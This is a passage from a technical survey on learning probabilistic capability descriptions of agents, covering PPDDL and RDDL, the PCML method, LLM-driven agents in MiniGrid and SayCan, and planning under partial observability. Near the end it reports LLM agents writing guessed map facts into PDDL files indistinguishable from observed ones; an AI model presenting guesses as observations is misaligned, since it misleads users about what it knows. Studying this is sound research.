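Changes caused by other people in the café are harder to describe. QACE assumes that nothing changes unless the robot acts, and in PPDDL facts change only through actions. If a customer takes a can while the robot is crossing the room, the can's disappearance has to be an effect of the robot's move. If any of ten cans might disappear, a single list of outcomes for moving would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. Giving each can its own probabilistic effect would avoid the long list, but those effects would have to be repeated in every action during which a customer might take something. *Extending PDDL to model stochastic decision processes* (Younes, 2003) proposed a version of PDDL with outside events and delayed effects, but the 2004 competition language was simpler.

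Scott Sanner developed RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, which replaced PPDDL in the probabilistic competitions of 2011 and 2014. A PPDDL file lists the actions and what each one changes, while an RDDL file lists the facts and gives each one a rule for its next value. According to pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, that value can depend on the current state and on any actions taking place. For example, the rule for at(location, item) could be that the item stays where it is with probability 0.95 at each step unless the robot picks it up. That one rule covers every item in the café, whatever the robot is doing. RDDL also allows several actions to happen at once, and Sanner's tutorial for ICAPS (2014) lists numeric quantities and partial observability among the language's other features.

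This flexibility makes RDDL less convenient for telling someone what a robot can do. The effects of pick-item would be spread over the rules for at, holding, empty-arm and has-charge, and a reader would have to find all four. The rules would also need to share an extra variable recording which of the three outcomes had occurred. If the rules for holding and has-charge made separate random choices, the robot would sometimes pick up the can and lose its charge in the same attempt, which the café robot never does. The extra variable would contain much the same list of outcomes as the PPDDL description, so a program could use it to produce a readable summary of pick-item. The summary would still have to mention that a customer might take the can first.

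## Capability models of agents driven by language models

QACE gives each of the café robot's capabilities one list of conditions and one fixed set of probabilities. This suits a robot whose grip fails about equally often wherever it is. But an agent driven by a language model may do well from one starting point and badly from another that looks just as easy, and a user would want to know which starting points it handles well.

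An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or only under certain conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They measure consistency, one part of reliability, by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the fraction of runs that succeed. Suppose an agent has to fetch a key that is in the kitchen in half the tasks and in the hall in the other half. An agent that always succeeds in the kitchen and never in the hall has a success rate of 50%, as does one that succeeds half the time in either room, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. The consistency score separates the two agents but doesn't show that the first one fails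 only when the key is in the hall.

PCML, a program by Bramblett and colleagues, learns descriptions of an agent's capabilities. It discovers the capabilities, as iCaML did for the game agent, and estimates the probabilities of their outcomes, as QACE did for the café robot. It also lets these probabilities depend on the starting state.

### Intents and effects

In PCML, a capability starts with an intent, which is a set of facts that the agent is supposed to bring about. The agent receives the intent as its task and pursues it in its own way. The rest of the description is a set of rules, each with a condition on the starting state and a list of possible effects with their probabilities. In the paper's cleaning example, the agent achieves the intent in 75% of runs when the condition holds. With invented details filled in, a description of this kind might look like this:

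```
capability:  clean the table
intent:      clean(table)

if holding(sponge) and not on(cup, table):
    75%   clean(table)
    25%   no change

if holding(sponge) and on(cup, table):
    30%   clean(table), on(cup, floor), not on(cup, table)
    70%   no change
```

The game agent's capabilities had no intent separate from their effects. "Defeat Ganon" was both the purpose of a capability and the change that the agent could bring about. Intent and effect differ when an agent fails or does more than its instructions require. In the second rule, the robot sometimes cleans the table but also knocks a cup to the floor, and a reader who knew only the intent would not expect the cup to fall.

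In PPDDL terms, the rules are conditional effects with probabilities inside them.

PCML finds the intents itself by letting the agent wander through a simulator and recording each change that the user's vocabulary can describe. It then proposes the same change for other objects of the same type. If a robot once put a green block on a yellow one, and there are four blocks, the program can propose all 12 ordered pairs. Some of these will be impossible, but starting from observed changes rules out many intents that the vocabulary can express but the agent can't achieve. The program repeats this search whenever it collects more data.

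### A pessimistic model and an optimistic one

For each capability, PCML groups starting states by the effects observed from them and builds two models from the groups. In the pessimistic model, a rule applies only in states where PCML has observed its effects. In the optimistic model, it applies in every state that the observations haven't ruled out, including all untested states.

A toy example shows the difference. A table is dirty, and a robot starts out holding a sponge, a cloth or nothing. It has tried to clean the table 20 times with the sponge and 20 times empty-handed.

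| In the robot's hand | Attempts so far | Pessimistic prediction | Optimistic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 15 clean, 5 no change | Clean 75% of the time | Clean 75% of the time |
| Nothing | 20 no change | No change | No change |
| Cloth | None | No change | Clean 75% of the time |

The condition for cleaning is "holding the sponge" in the pessimistic model and "not empty-handed" in the optimistic one. The two models differ only when the robot is holding the cloth, so the next test should have the robot pick up the cloth and try to clean the table.

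If the agent also succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts with the cloth, the cloth joins the sponge's group. Both models then have the disjunctive condition (one with alternatives) "holding the sponge or holding the cloth". If the table stays dirty all 20 times, the cloth joins the empty hand's group, and both models require the sponge. If the cloth leaves streaks and the vocabulary has a word for them, the cloth gets its own group.

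The program needs to repeat each query, because a single attempt with the cloth has a 25% chance of failing even if the cloth works as well as the sponge. If that one attempt failed, the program would group the cloth with the empty hand. Bramblett and colleagues ran each query 25 times.

### Searching for a test

The test is obvious in the toy case. In a larger world, an agent may need a dozen steps to reach a state where the two models' predictions differ, and any of those steps can fail. PCML therefore uses policies as queries, as QACE does.

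To find a good policy, the program simulates both models side by side and keeps a probability distribution over states for each. In the toy case, the two distributions are still identical after the robot picks up the cloth. After it tries to clean, the pessimistic model puts all of its probability on a dirty table, while the optimistic model puts 75% on a clean one. The program compares them by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

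½ × (|0 − 0.75| + |1 − 0.25|) = 0.75

Cleaning with the sponge would give a distance of zero, so it would be a useless test.

The number of possible sequences grows too fast to check them all. PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences and spends most of its effort on extending the promising ones. At each state s, the search picks the capability c with the highest value of

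Q(s, c) + κ √(ln N(s) / N(s, c))

Here Q(s, c) is the current estimate of how far apart the models will end up if the agent uses c, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, c) is the number of those visits on which the search tried c. The second term is a bonus for capabilities that the search has tried less often. With the paper's setting of κ = √2 and 100 visits to a state, the bonus is about 0.96 for a capability tried 10 times and about 0.43 for one tried 50 times. The program runs 1,000 rounds of this search for each query.

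The two versions are PCML-E, which tracks the full distributions, and PCML-S, which follows one sampled state at a time. PCML-S looks for states that one model allows and the other rules out, because reaching such a state immediately refutes the model that rules it out. Seeing a clean table once after the agent uses the cloth would refute the pessimistic model, but seeing a dirty table once would refute neither, since the optimistic model allows for failure a quarter of the time.

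### What the convergence results assume

The first theorem is about soundness and completeness, as with QACE, but it compares a model with the data collected so far, not with the agent. In the main text, the theorem states that the pessimistic model is sound and complete and that the optimistic model is sound. The appendix instead proves that the optimistic model is complete. The appendix must be right, because in the toy case, before anyone has seen the cloth work, the optimistic model predicts that it will clean the table.

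The other theorems connect the models to the agent, and all assume that the vocabulary can express how the agent behaves. A finite set of facts and capabilities allows only finitely many transitions, so some finite set of further observations would make the two models agree. If the models agree and the observations include every possible outcome of each capability in each state where the program tried it, both models match the agent. The variational distance goes to zero as the number of samples grows without limit.

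A finite number of states can still be enormous, since 20 true-or-false facts give more than a million combinations. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) studies the simpler case in which the result of every action is certain. It proves that learning a useful model whose plans never fail may take exponentially many samples, and identifies extra assumptions that make the problem manageable.

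The requirement to have seen every outcome is also hard to check. Agreement between the two models is a good sign that the program has covered the starting states, but they would also agree if both lacked a rare outcome. (The paper's last theorem omits this requirement, but its proof covers only the case where the data are complete.) An outcome that never appears in 25 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi similarly complain that AI evaluation in general readily shows that a model can do something but rarely gives rigorous statistical evidence that it can't.

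The assumption about vocabulary seems the most doubtful for agents driven by language models, so the theorems are less useful than the experiments for these agents. One of the paper's agents moves around a grid, and the vocabulary records only which quarter of the grid it is in. If the agent succeeds from one cell but fails from another in the same quarter, no rule in this vocabulary can be exactly right. The learned percentage is then an average over the cells where the tests put the agent, and a second tester who used different cells could correctly get a different percentage.

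### What the agents did

Two of the agents use language models to choose their actions. In MiniGrid, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini has to cross a 7-by-7 grid with patches of lava, a locked green door, a locked blue door and the blue door's key. SayCan is a simulated robot that handles four blocks and a cup on a tabletop. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chooses among the robot's ready-made skills, such as picking up the yellow block and placing it somewhere.

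A third agent learned to prepare dishes in Overcooked, a kitchen game, through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. Bramblett and colleagues also tested a small vision-language model that arranges blocks from pictures, and LAO*, a conventional planner, on several puzzles.

| Agent | Intent | What PCML found |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Go to the north-west | Succeeds 10% of the time; picks up a key and opens a door unnecessarily |
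| MiniGrid | Get the blue key, which is in the south-west | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails from near the key |
| SayCan | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time; picks up the whole tower 40% of the time; also unstacks blocks or knocks them over |
| LAO* | Place block A | Puts it on C if C is clear, otherwise on B |

The blue key example is the best argument for learning such descriptions by testing, because a developer writing one by hand would probably assume, as most people would, that an agent that can fetch a key from across the grid can also pick it up from close by. Knowing about the problem doesn't make it easy to avoid. If the agent first had to go to the north-west, and the 10% figure applied to that trip, both steps would succeed only about 8% of the time.

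SayCan's failures are more informative than its success rate. If the robot leaves the green block where it was, it needs to try again, but if it picks up the whole tower, someone probably has to clean up afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues criticise average success rates for not distinguishing a harmless formatting error from a deleted file.

Bramblett and colleagues trace some of SayCan's trouble to its object detector, which often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when they are close together. A better language model wouldn't fix that. But a capability model treats the language model, the detector and the arm as a single black box, so it can show that the combination fails but not which part to replace. If the vocabulary had a predicate for two blocks being close together, the capability model could at least include that condition. Without one, the 6% is an average over blocks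 that are close together and blocks that are far apart.

The finding about LAO* describes a preference rather than a limit. The planner can put A on B, but when C is also clear, it breaks the tie in favour of C. Someone who read the rule as a limit would wrongly conclude that the planner can't put A on B until C is covered. Bramblett and colleagues regard separating preferences from real constraints as an open problem.

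GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are small models, and much stronger ones are now available. The percentages apply only to these two agents, with their particular instructions and tools, so they don't show the limits of language models in general.

### How accurate the models were

To measure the learned model's accuracy, Bramblett and colleagues ran each agent through a thousand episodes of 10 to 30 capabilities and compared the results with the model's predictions. They used a version of variational distance that counts each distinct transition once, so a transition that came up twice weighs as much as one that came up hundreds of times.

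The baseline used the same learning code but tested the agent with random sequences of 30 capabilities. PCML-S ended with a distance about 60% lower than the baseline on MiniGrid and about 20% lower on SayCan. On Overcooked, PCML-E did best, with a distance about 60% lower than the baseline. With LAO* in a blocks world with uncertain results, random testing eventually caught up but needed 19 times as many capability executions. In another puzzle, about emergency crews, PCML consistently found transitions that are reachable only through particular sequences, and random testing didn't.

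The smaller gain on SayCan fits the robot's behaviour. A planned test is less useful if the agent rarely reaches the state the plan requires, and the vision-language model had the same problem with its blocks.

These comparisons are good evidence that choosing the tests helps, as it did with the delivery agent. They are weaker evidence about how far a user could trust the result, partly because Bramblett and colleagues removed every rule that never achieves its intent, and every capability that they had never seen succeed, before the evaluation. They did this to concentrate on what the agents can achieve, but a person deciding where not to use an agent needs the rules about failure. "Fails from near the key" looks like the kind of rule that they removed. The distances don't show how well the models predict what happens when an agent fails, such as whether it stands still or walks into the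 lava.

The filter could also remove a real ability by chance. An agent that achieves an intent 6% of the time has about a 21% chance of never achieving it in 25 runs.

### Exact conditions and readable ones

The accuracy makes the conditions harder to read. A pessimistic condition is in effect a list of the states where the program has observed the rule's effects, and each state specifies every fact in the vocabulary. In the toy case, the only fact that varied was what the robot was holding. If the vocabulary also covered ten irrelevant facts, such as whether the window is open, "holding the sponge" would correspond to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The program can't drop the window from the condition until it has tested the robot with the window open and with it closed. A partly tested agent could therefore have a long condition full of true but irrelevant details. The short phrases in the table of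 findings, such as "from the north-west", are summaries that the researchers wrote for a few capabilities they considered important.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports experiments in which people answered questions using sets of rules. Longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on how many answers they got right. This is mildly encouraging for long rule lists, although it probably wouldn't hold for a thousand clauses.

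Naming recurring combinations of facts is an obvious remedy, but it slowed readers down in the 2018 results, presumably because they had to look up what each new name meant. A companion paper, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), sets out the hypothesis that the names would speed readers up.

Lifting shortens a STRIPS model by replacing named objects with variables, but it works only if objects of the same kind behave alike. Bramblett and colleagues wrote algorithms to lift their learned models, and the lifted versions predicted the agents' behavior badly. For example, the MiniGrid agent can pick up the key from some quarters of the grid and not from others, even when the connections between the quarters are the same. A lifted rule such as "the agent can get the key from any quarter connected to the key's quarter" treats these quarters alike, so it is wrong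 about some of them. The published models are therefore grounded, meaning that they name particular places and objects.

This makes an agent harder to explain, because a grounded description of one grid doesn't carry over to the next. A planner that works only from the connections would treat two similarly connected quarters the same way, but GPT-4.1-mini apparently responds to some other difference between them, which nobody has identified. With the right extra predicate, a short lifted rule might still fit.

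PCML's two models could also help with readability if users saw both. The description could give the result where the models agree and the label "untested" where they differ. The program outputs only the pessimistic model, which Bramblett and colleagues consider safer in unfamiliar states. It probably is safer for a planner, but users may mistake gaps in the testing for real limits, as with other conservative models.

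Nobody has tested any of this on users. Participants in Verma and colleagues' study of the Zelda-like game did well, but they read only six short, lifted descriptions without probabilities. Their results are therefore weak evidence that users would understand long, grounded descriptions with several outcomes each. Other researchers have looked for readable models outside PDDL. In *ATLAS*, for example, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to sort an agent's recorded actions and observations into categories, and then learn a diagram of the agent's typical strategies, with a probability on each step.

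Keeping a description up to date would also take work. Bramblett and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for each learning run on MiniGrid and up to two days for most of the other agents, and a company can replace the language model behind its product at any time. Two of these researchers helped organise Schloss Dagstuhl's January 2026 seminar *User-Aligned Assessment of AI Systems*, on agents that keep changing once people are using them. One question there was what interfaces new AI systems should provide so that others can keep assessing them. PCML needs a simulator in which it can start the agent from chosen states, and many commercial agents don't come with one.

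## Agents and observers that cannot see the whole state

The interrogation algorithm, iCaML, QACE and PCML all assume full observability, meaning that nothing relevant to the agent's behaviour is hidden. This assumption can fail in three ways, which people often confuse. The agent may not see the whole state, as when a café robot can't tell whether a can is wet. The person or program learning the description may see only part of what happens, for instance because the robot's arm blocks the camera. Or the user's vocabulary may have no word for something that matters, even if the robot and the tester can both see it.

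Each problem has a different remedy. A robot that can't tell wet cans from dry ones needs a sensor or an action that checks. A learner with a blocked camera needs more recordings or a way to infer what happened out of view. If the vocabulary lacks the word "wet", more data won't help much, because the description can't record which cans are wet.

### The wet can

Suppose that a robot always lifts dry cans and never lifts wet ones. Of the cans it meets, 70% are dry, and the wet ones stay wet. The user's vocabulary has no predicate for wetness. A tester who lets the robot try once on each of many cans will see it succeed 70% of the time, and a learning program will produce something like this in PPDDL:

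```
(:capability lift-can
  :parameters (?c)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?c) (empty-arm))
  :effect (probabilistic
            0.7 (and (holding ?c) (not (on-table ?c))
                     (not (empty-arm)))
            0.3 (and)))
```

If the first attempt fails, the can must be wet and the robot will never lift it, but a reader of this description would expect a 70% chance of success on the second attempt.

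| Attempts allowed on one can | Predicted chance of success | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 70% |

A planner using this description would estimate an average of about 1.4 attempts per can. Without a limit on retries, the robot would stay at the first wet can forever.

The mistake comes from PPDDL's rule that only the current state and action affect what happens next, which is known as the Markov assumption:

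P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, everything earlier) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The assumption holds for this robot if the state includes whether the can is wet. If the description omits this, a can that the robot has just failed to lift looks the same as one it has never touched, although its chance of lifting the first is 0% and the second 70%. The 70% reflects the mix of wet and dry cans rather than the arm's reliability.

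The usual accuracy checks might not reveal the error. If the test data contain one attempt per can, the predicted probabilities match the observed ones, so the variational distance is close to zero. A tester who ran all the trials on a single can would get a success rate of 0% or 100%, depending on the can. The best test is to try the same can again after a failure. If the success rate drops sharply, the description probably lacks a relevant fact.

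Even without a word for "wet", the description could record whether the robot has already lifted this can or failed to lift it. A lift would have a 70% chance of success on a can the robot has not tried, would always succeed after a success, and would never succeed after a failure. The Markov assumption would hold again. The user would know when to stop retrying, but would not know that drying the can might help.

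### When a predicate can safely be left out

Most planning descriptions leave out something that matters. In the standard toy world of blocks, a robot can pick up a block if its hand is empty and nothing is on the block. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2016) points out that a real arm also has to reach the block without hitting the others. The usual description would be correct only for an unusual robot, such as an infinitely tall one that picks up blocks by suction.

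They call a shortened description Markovian if working through any sequence of actions one step at a time with that description gives the same prediction as running the whole sequence in the full world and dropping the missing predicates only at the end. In their example, a robot picks up a block and places it somewhere else, but the vocabulary can't express that the block is in the gripper. "Place" must then have two possible results, because either the block moves or the gripper was empty and nothing happens. Under the short description, a block that is picked up and placed may therefore stay where it was, whereas in the full world it always moves. A planner using the short description couldn't find any plan that was certain to move a block.

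The wet can is a less obvious case. If the robot tries to lift a can twice, both methods allow it to end up holding the can or to leave it on the table, but with different probabilities. But if the robot puts down a can and tries to lift it again, the short description allows the second lift to fail, even though the can must be dry because the robot was holding it. The description is therefore not Markovian by the definition of Srivastava and colleagues.

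They prove that it is safe to drop a predicate if no action depends on it, either in a precondition or in the condition of a conditional effect. If wiping a can makes the towel damp and nothing depends on the towel, the vocabulary doesn't need a word for that. Dropping a predicate that an action does depend on can cause trouble, but only if the agent can get into a situation where the missing fact rules out one of the listed results. If every attempt were on a fresh can, for example, 0.7 would be correct each time. (The game agent's missing arrow caused a similar error. Local connectivity fails in both cases, since the robot can't turn a wet can into a dry one.)

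Sometimes the agent controls the missing condition. In the block example, the robot's choice of direction determines whether the gripper ends up to the left or the right of the block. A description without directions would list both results, and a reader would probably assume that chance decides between them. Srivastava and colleagues mark such a list as "angelic", which means that the agent can choose the result. They also suggest a notation for effects that take too much computation to work out, such as which other blocks a newly placed block will obstruct. The notation indicates only that some obstructions may appear. This would also help human readers, who would otherwise have to assume that nothing else changes.

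### Belief states and sensing

Now suppose that the vocabulary includes "wet" but the robot can't see whether a can is wet. The robot's belief state is the set of states that fit everything it has observed. In planning, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every state in this set. Before the robot touches a can, its belief state contains one state where the can is wet and one where it is dry, so the robot doesn't know whether the can is wet.

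If n facts are unknown, a belief state can contain up to 2ⁿ states. Each belief state is a set of states, so the number of possible belief states grows much faster, as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ (Rintanen 2004, *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*). For example, three cans, each wet or dry, have 8 possible states and 256 sets of states. Ten cans have 1,024 states and more than 10³⁰⁸ sets.

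A belief state can also give each possible state a probability. Suppose the robot has a moisture sensor that is right 90% of the time. Before the reading, the chance that a can is dry is 0.7. If the sensor reads "dry", the chance becomes

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95

If it reads "wet", the chance falls to about 0.21. A failed lift is more informative than either reading, because it reduces the chance to zero.

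Using the sensor is a sensing action, which changes what the robot knows without changing the can. A plan with sensing can have branches, such as "check the can, wipe it if it is wet, then lift it". When the plan branches, the robot must know whether the can is wet, meaning that it either knows the can is wet or knows it is dry. To be sure that the lift will succeed, the robot must know, more specifically, that the can is dry.

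Ordinary PDDL has no direct way to write "unknown", because any fact missing from the initial state counts as false, as *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) notes. If wet(can1) is left out, the can counts as dry, even if nobody has checked.

### Turning knowledge into ordinary facts

One solution is to add facts about what the agent knows to the vocabulary and use an ordinary planner. Palacios and Geffner did this in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2009) for conformant planning, in which the agent has to reach its goal without observing anything along the way. Their method assumes that each action has only one possible result in each state, so the only uncertainty is about the starting state.

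The simplest version replaces each fact L with two new facts. KL means the agent knows L is true, and K¬L means it knows L is false. If neither holds, L is unknown. A precondition L becomes KL, so the agent can't take the action if L is true but the agent doesn't know it.

Each conditional effect becomes two rules. For the robot, "if the can is dry, lifting it makes holding true" turns into:

```
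if K(not wet)     then add    K(holding)
if not K(wet)     then delete K(not holding)
```

The rule that adds K(holding) covers a robot that knows the can is dry, and so knows it will be holding the can after lifting it. The other rule covers a robot that doesn't know the can is wet, and so can't be sure its hand is still empty after trying to lift the can. If the robot has a towel, and wiping always dries a can, the planner can find the plan "wipe, then lift". This plan works for every can, although the robot will wipe many that are already dry.

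Every plan found this way works in the original problem, but the simple version misses some plans because it can't reason by cases. In an example from Palacios and Geffner, an object is at l1 or l2, and a robot has to move it to l3 without finding out where it is. Picking up from an empty place does nothing. The robot can try both places:

| Step | If the object started at l1 | If it started at l2 |
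|---|---|---|
| Pick up at l1 | in the hand | at l2 |
| Drop at l3 | at l3 | at l2 |
| Pick up at l2 | at l3 | in the hand |
| Drop at l3 | at l3 | at l3 |

The object is at l3 in both cases, but the simple version still records its location as unknown. The full method adds facts of the form KL/t, meaning that L must be true if t was true at the start. After the second step, the planner has "at l3, if it started at l1", and after the fourth it also has "at l3, if it started at l2". The object must have started at l1 or l2, so a merge action combines the two facts into K(at l3), meaning that the object is known to be at l3.

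Adding such facts for every possible starting state would take exponential space, but this usually isn't necessary. With ten cans, lifting the third depends only on whether it is wet, so the planner needs two cases per can, or 20 in total, instead of 1,024. Palacios and Geffner define a problem's conformant width, which is roughly how many uncertainties the planner has to consider together. The size of the complete translation is exponential in the width, but the width is small for most standard test problems. Their planner, T0, did best in the conformant part of the 2006 planning competition.

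They admit that few practical problems are purely conformant, since most robots can sense their surroundings. In 2009, Albore, Palacios and Geffner extended the approach to problems with sensing, using a similar measure of width.

### How much harder planning becomes

The worst cases are much harder than in classical planning. Rintanen's paper completed a set of results on how hard it is to decide whether any plan is certain to reach the goal.

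| What the agent can see | Actions and starting state | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Certain results, known start | PSPACE-complete |
| Everything | Uncertain results | EXP-complete |
| Nothing | Uncertain results or start | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | Uncertain results or start | 2-EXP-complete |

PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. EXP problems can take exponential time, EXPSPACE problems can need exponential memory, and 2-EXP problems can take doubly exponential time, where the exponent is itself exponential. Rintanen traces the increase in complexity to hidden facts and branching plans. Hidden facts force the planner to work with sets of states, and there are exponentially more sets than states. Branching plans require the planner to find a way to continue from every branch.

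If the agent only has to succeed with some given probability, such as 80%, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Even a finite set of states has infinitely many probability distributions over it, and a longer plan might always do slightly better. Limiting the length of plans makes the problem solvable again, and a robot's battery sets such a limit in practice.

These are worst cases, and Palacios and Geffner's planners show that many problems with hidden facts are manageable. But the interrogation algorithm, QACE and PCML all search for tests that distinguish between candidate models. If the agent couldn't see the whole state, the search would also have to track what the agent knows, so finding tests would presumably take much longer.

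### Are descriptions of knowledge easy to read?

Some descriptions of an agent's knowledge are easy to read. "If the robot knows that the can is dry, it can pick it up" is no harder to read than the same sentence without "knows". It is also more accurate for a robot that won't touch a can until it has checked that the can is dry. Given the version without "knows", a customer who can see that the can is dry would wonder why the robot doesn't pick it up.

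But a complete description also needs the rule for losing knowledge. The second rule for lifting is roughly "unless the robot knows that the can is wet, it will no longer know that it isn't holding the can", which most people would have to read several times. The facts about cases add conditions such as "known to be at l3 if it started at l1". These details suit a planner, but a description for users should probably include only what the agent has to know beforehand and what it finds out.

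A tester can't directly check what a black-box agent knows, but can control what it has had a chance to observe. "The robot has seen the can" may therefore be a better precondition than "the robot knows where the can is". The first is easier to test, and most users would understand it. That precondition would still be wrong for a robot that sees the can and then forgets where it was.

Another possibility is to give each fact its own probability. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), which describes a robot planner that uses a vision-language model, defines goals as facts that must hold with at least a given probability, but its system treats each fact as either true or false. The paper leaves tracking the system's beliefs to future work. A list of probabilities would be fairly readable, but it loses the connections between facts. If an object is equally likely to be in either of two places, the list gives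 50% for each, and a reader can't tell that it must be in one of them.

Verma and colleagues' user study doesn't answer any of these questions, because everything in the Zelda-like game was visible.

### Learning from partly hidden pictures

A learner can have a limited view even if the agent doesn't. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) describes NeSyAM, a program that learns STRIPS descriptions from sequences of partly hidden images. If the robot's gripper is out of view after it picks up block A, the image doesn't show whether the robot is holding A, but the program may be able to tell from later images.

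NeSyAM generates complete sequences of states that obey the rules of STRIPS and adjusts its model so that these sequences fit the images and the final state. An earlier program, ROSAME-I, translates each image into facts separately and checks that consecutive images are consistent. It can therefore infer wrong facts when the gripper is hidden in an image, and these errors distort the actions it learns.

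The researchers tested both programs on six domains, including Logistics and two versions of the blocks world. For each pair of an action and a predicate, the program had to decide whether the action requires the predicate and leaves it true, adds it, deletes it or doesn't involve it. The predicate was part of the action in 90 of the 191 pairs. The table shows how many pairs each program classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

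| What was hidden | NeSyAM, relevant pairs (of 90) | ROSAME-I, relevant pairs (of 90) | NeSyAM, irrelevant pairs (of 101) | ROSAME-I, irrelevant pairs (of 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 87.0 | 28.3 | 96.3 |
| Random parts of the images | 88.3 | 61.3 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
| Parts relevant to the action | 89.3 | 68.0 | 24.3 | 59.0 |

When the view is blocked, NeSyAM is much better at finding the conditions and effects that matter, but it also includes many that don't. Even with everything visible, it gave about 73 of the 101 irrelevant predicates a role in an action. As with other overcautious descriptions, users could mistake the false preconditions for real limits.

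Kikaj and colleagues attribute these errors to a known limit of passive learning. If a fact was true every time an action succeeded, the records can't show whether the action required it. ROSAME-I uses a built-in preference to settle such cases, while NeSyAM relies only on the records. Records in which the irrelevant facts are sometimes false would also settle them.

The test also gave the program much more information than a warehouse security camera would. The first image was always complete, and the program received the name and objects of every action and a full list of the facts true at the end. The sequences were only five or ten actions long.

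*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes Pinductor, a system that uses a language model to propose POMDPs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard probabilistic model of an agent that sees only part of the state. Pinductor evaluates the proposed models against the agent's observations, without access to the hidden states. The researchers compared it with POMDP Coder, which can see the hidden states while learning. When tuning the two systems, they found that POMDP Coder did best with no extra reward for exploring, but Pinductor needed one because it has to explore to find out which state it is in.

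### Agents that write PDDL as they explore

In the systems described so far, someone other than the agent wrote or learned the description. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had the agent write its own. Their system, PDDLego+, uses a language model to write PDDL files for a text-based world it has not seen before. It is given the actions' names and parameters and some general information about the environment, but has to work out the preconditions and effects itself.

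PDDLego+ avoids the problem of unknown facts by planning only within the part of the world it has seen. In one game, the agent has to find a coin in a building with up to 11 rooms. A language model describes the current room and its doors in PDDL files, and chooses a goal that the agent can already reach, such as going through one of the doors. An ordinary planner finds the steps, the agent carries them out, and the language model adds what the agent sees to the files. The language model revises the files if the planner can't find a plan or if the plan fails in the game, for example because a door was closed.

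With OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, PDDLego+ found the coin in 86% of trials. It succeeded in 38% of trials in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has to find objects and then, for example, heat or slice them. When the same model chose the actions directly, it found the coin in 52% of trials and succeeded in 5% of trials in ALFWorld. Across four language models and both environments, PDDLego+ had a higher success rate than choosing actions directly in six of eight comparisons.

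Gong and colleagues reused ten action descriptions that PDDLego+ had written in successful searches for the coin, this time in new searches. Only three were complete. Five left out a parameter of the action for opening a door, and two left out the requirement about closed doors when moving. The complete descriptions led to success in 67% of the new trials, and both kinds of faulty description led to success in 40%. A faulty description can still produce a working plan if the plan doesn't depend on the part that is wrong.

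In one successful trial, the language model made another kind of mistake by naming rooms after doors. The agent was in a kitchen with a closed "patio door" to the south and a closed "plain door" to the west, and the model created two rooms called "patio" and "plain". The plan worked because the agent could still open a door and go through it, but a person reading the file would look for a room called "plain". In other trials, the model recorded a wine bottle in a cabinet where the agent had never seen one, or left out rooms that the agent had already visited.

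In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied when language models write guesses into PDDL. They compared conservative agents, which plan only with what they have observed, with aggressive agents, which guess the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal. In a version of the coin game with nine rooms, some agents received statistics, for example that one room is directly east of another 86% of the time. The study tested Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

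Both approaches solved a similar share of the problems. Conservative agents usually had far fewer failed attempts, but on the household tasks the aggressive agents that wrote PDDL failed less often than the conservative ones. Aggressive agents made about 40% fewer calls to the language model when they had the statistics, but saved few calls without them.

The aggressive agents that wrote PDDL treated likely facts almost as certain. The files couldn't record the 86%, so the connection between the two rooms looked the same as one the agent had seen. At least 30% of the connections in these files were unobserved. A user reading a file couldn't tell which parts were guesses, although a simple label on each fact would solve this. Huang and colleagues calculated the experiment's statistics from the test problems themselves, so the statistics were accurate, and the results don't show how badly the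 agents would do with misleading statistics.

These guesses are about where things are, not what the actions do. An agent can have a correct description of what opening and closing a door does but still have a wrong map, so a user would need to check the two separately.

### A theorem about capable agents

Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned its world's transition probabilities, because a tester can recover them by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. This extends an earlier theorem, which covered agents that see everything and never act at random, to agents that see only part of the state or nothing useful at all.

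Suppose the tester wants to know the probability p that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The tester gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can start by moving left, and then s′ must follow at most k of the next n times a is taken in s. Or it can start by moving right, and then s′ must follow more than k of those times. A capable agent will usually start with the move that gives it the better chance, which is moving right when k is low and moving left when k is high. The value of k where the agent switches, divided by n, is an estimate of p.

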